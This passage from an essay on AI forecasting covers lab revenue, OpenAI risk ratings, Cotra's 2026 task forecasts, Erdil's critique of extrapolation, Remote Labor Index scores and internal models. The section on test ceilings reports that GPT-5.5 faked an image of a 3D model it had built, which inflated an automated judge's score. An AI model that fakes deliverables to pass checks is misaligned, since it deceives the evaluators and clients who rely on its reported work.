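| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
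| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% chance of medium | Medium |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% chance of high | High |
| OpenAI raises its rating for models acting autonomously | Low | 65% chance of medium | Medium |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

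### Revenue, risk and public concern in 2025

The survey gave respondents an outdated starting point for extending the revenue trend. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the forecast error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents wrote that they expected it to double or triple.

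Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue instead of annualised revenue. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above the year's total. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly had the annualised figure in mind and two the yearly total. Cotra did misread the question, as she admits on Planned Obsolescence. The mistake probably didn't lower her forecast of $17 billion, because she reached it by multiplying the survey's starting figure, although it was very close to the companies' actual total for 2025.

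Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result, compared with 70–87% on the five benchmarks.

The risk ratings come from OpenAI's own four-level framework, so forecasters had no trend line to extend. A single event happening after a 30% forecast is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, but the respondents' reasons are more informative. Many argued that models would struggle to devise new biological or chemical threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. However, OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered models that meaningfully help people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

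The median forecast for public concern was about three times too high, a proportionally larger error than the one for revenue. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to push the figure above 5%, and others probably just picked a round number. The same group's revenue forecast was too low, so a general rule to "expect more from AI" would have improved that forecast but made the one for public concern worse.

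### Revenue in 2026

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the three companies' annualised revenue would reach $110 billion in December, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, matching her best guess for 2025. However, $110 billion would be a 3.6-fold increase, and fivefold growth would give about $150 billion.

Her median now looks too low. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to its stock market filing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Together they total about $131 billion, excluding xAI.

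Growth has slowed at both companies, by very different amounts. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, and at that pace it would grow 4.6-fold over a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the reasons for the slowdown include unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and a seasonal dip in use.

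Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose about 14% in October, close to the earlier pace. A single good month can raise the annualised figure substantially, because the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription revenue. Multiplying the third quarter's reported revenue by four gives only $68 billion. Anthropic also warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

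*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew about 50% between the second and third quarters and then stayed flat for two months. It ended November about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Forlini cites a report that customers' poor reception of GPT-6.2 was partly to blame. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Knowing the index result in advance would have given a forecaster no reason to predict the stall.

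Two months is a short time, and OpenAI won't say how it calculates the figure. Customers can also move between developers, so the combined revenue of several companies should be easier to extrapolate than one company's.

Some forecasters have responded by adding measures that are closer to the outcome they care about. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes separate forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift (how much AI speeds up AI research). The group averages the three and gives uplift the most weight, because the level of uplift that would correspond to fully automated coding is clearer than the level of revenue that would.

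### The argument about tasks AI cannot yet do

In March 2025, Ege Erdil made a broader case against extrapolation in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He accepts that extending a trend is often the more reliable way to forecast tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but he objects to using it for tasks that AI does very badly or can't do at all. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, all of which people considered central to AI nine years later.

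Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it roughly like this:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%

The first number is the share of US work, measured by pay, that language models could affect. The second is the share of that work that would be worth the cost of automating, and the third is the productivity gain on each automated task. Erdil thinks the result is reasonable for a technology that is just a better version of the language models of 2024. But the result is proportional to the 0.20, which depends on what those models could do. If AI became able to do 60% of the work, the same calculation would give 2.4%.

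Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain instead. The brain shows that some learning method can produce human-level ability with an amount of compute that developers already have, so they lack only the method. He assumes that the total compute needed to find it lies between what developers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and a physical upper limit on what evolution could have used, 10⁴⁵. He spreads the probability evenly over those 15 powers of ten. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15, which gives them a 20% chance of finding the method by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher than 10%, since developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

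This still relies on extrapolation, because the thousandfold growth is a forecast from the compute trend. The answer also depends heavily on the upper limit. If the limit were 10³⁵ instead, the same growth would cover three of the five powers of ten, or 60%.

The argument is hard to test in advance. It implies that AI will gain abilities that no chart shows, but not which ones or when. Almost any new ability would seem to confirm it, and a year without one wouldn't refute it. Ng's table is a striking example partly because Erdil chose it with hindsight. He acknowledges that forecasting gets harder where there are no clear trends.

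A fairer test needs forecasts about specific tasks that AI couldn't yet do at the time of the forecast. The 2016 expert survey collected such forecasts, and by 2023 its median dates had been too early as often as too late. This is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate new abilities, although nobody knows how many of those experts were extrapolating from trends.

### Ten tasks for 2026

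The ten tasks in Cotra's January forecasts are a more recent test. She was fairly sure that AI couldn't yet do any of them, and she listed them separately from quantities "with pre-existing trends". They cover five areas, each with one task she gave an 80% chance and one she gave a 20% chance. Her review on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives their status in mid-August.

| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
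|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the new card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
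| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Missing trends do not seem to be the main cause of Cotra's underpredictions, since her forecasts fell furthest short in mathematics, which had some of the best data, including several benchmarks and a yearly olympiad. Several AI systems got full marks at the olympiad in July. Nobody had kept a comparable record of AI systems organising parties or weddings, yet progress there was about as slow as she expected.

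One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof, whereas a wedding depends on months of dealings with caterers, photographers and guests. Cotra thinks AI agents lack the reliability and judgment for that. Even the birthday party puzzled her, because AI seemed able to do each part, yet she couldn't find a clear case of an AI doing the whole job.

This is a small test, with one forecaster and five areas. It also doesn't refute Erdil, who criticizes people for assuming that future AI will do much the same things as present AI. Cotra had allowed for new abilities when she chose her probabilities. Her results suggest that a forecaster can allow for them reasonably well without a trend line, and that having a trend line doesn't prevent large misses.

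### The Remote Labor Index

Erdil wrote that no good benchmark for remote work existed. He added that models would score so badly on one that a straight-line extrapolation might put success decades or even centuries away. Seven months later, Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects.

The index has 240 projects that freelancers had done for paying clients, such as animating an advertisement, designing a ring or drawing up a floor plan. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took a person 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, reports that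 evaluators agree 94.4% of the time.

| Date | Best score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The middle two scores are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic reported the last one for Claude Fable 5.2.

When the test launched, there was no trend in its scores to extrapolate. A forecaster could have assumed that general capability would keep rising at the ECI's 14 points a year, but she would also have needed to know how steeply scores on this test rise with capability. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, a year of progress at that rate would raise a score of 2.5% to 7%. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, it would raise the score to 33%. She couldn't have inferred the slope from one score near zero, so the jump to 41.3% could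 have happened without any acceleration in AI progress.

By February there were two data points, but they differed by only four projects, which could easily be chance. A straight line through them reaches about 9% in November 2026 and 100% around 2041, much as Erdil had warned.

Extrapolation worked much better once scores had risen from the bottom of the scale. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 15.8%. A straight line from the launch score through that one gives 25% for November, but an S-shaped curve through the same two points gives 42%, almost exactly the actual result. The close match is partly luck, because some of the measured rise came from better testing conditions rather than better models. According to Brand and Burnham, models in the earliest runs had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours, supplied more than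 30 professional applications and had a second AI criticise each draft.

METR's time horizon wouldn't have helped forecast results on the Remote Labor Index, because it depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. On the index, success rates are flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Models take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

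Even a correct forecast of the index would not show how much paid work AI can take over, because each project in it comes with all the necessary information and requires no discussion with the client. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that whole jobs disappear. Epoch AI also gave six models, including Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work, and Hong reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

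### Where tests stop working

A test is as uninformative near its ceiling as it is near its floor. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, a model with a score of *p* gains this much from one more point of capability:

change in score ≈ α × *p* × (1 − *p*)

At ARC-AGI's slope, one ECI point adds about 5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but only 0.6 to a score of 97%. Flawed questions can easily hide a change that small. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, separate analyses suggest that 5–10% of the problems contain errors.

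Someone who forecasts 97% on a nearly solved test may therefore be right about the score and badly wrong about what the models can do. The ceiling also makes it harder to rule out dramatic progress. In early 2026, when METR could narrow Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon only to between 5 and 66 hours, Cotra wrote that for the first time she saw no "solid trend" she could extend to rule out fully automated AI research soon. She still put the chance of it happening that year at only about 10%, but she based this on her judgment of what research requires, which no chart could confirm.

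Testers can add harder tasks, though the new version measures something slightly different. Grading also gets harder. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on earlier models, whose work human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge scored GPT-5.5, which was not among those models, at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and the only way to notice was to open the 3D model itself. A forecaster who extrapolated from the judge's scores would have greatly overestimated the rise.

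### Models that companies keep internal

Public trends mostly describe models that companies have chosen to release or let outsiders test. Anthropic at first considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release, and the public got a model of that class only in June 2026, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). A month earlier, METR had already measured a preview's time horizon at roughly twice the one from which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel started its forecasts.

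A constant delay between building a model and releasing it lowers the level of a published trend but doesn't change its slope. If the best internal models are six months ahead, an ECI chart rising 14 points a year is about 7 points behind them, and a published time horizon that doubles every 131 days would be too short by a factor of 2.6. The delay matters little for forecasts of public scores, but a forecast of what the leading companies can do internally starts too low, as the revenue forecasts did.

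A changing delay also distorts the slope. Suppose that internal progress is steady, but over one year companies lengthen the delay from three months to nine. The public chart shows only six months of progress in twelve, and the ECI appears to rise 7 points instead of 14. Forecasters could mistake this for a technical slowdown and lower their forecasts. If the companies later released everything at once, the chart would jump back to its old line, and those forecasters would be surprised by progress made months earlier.
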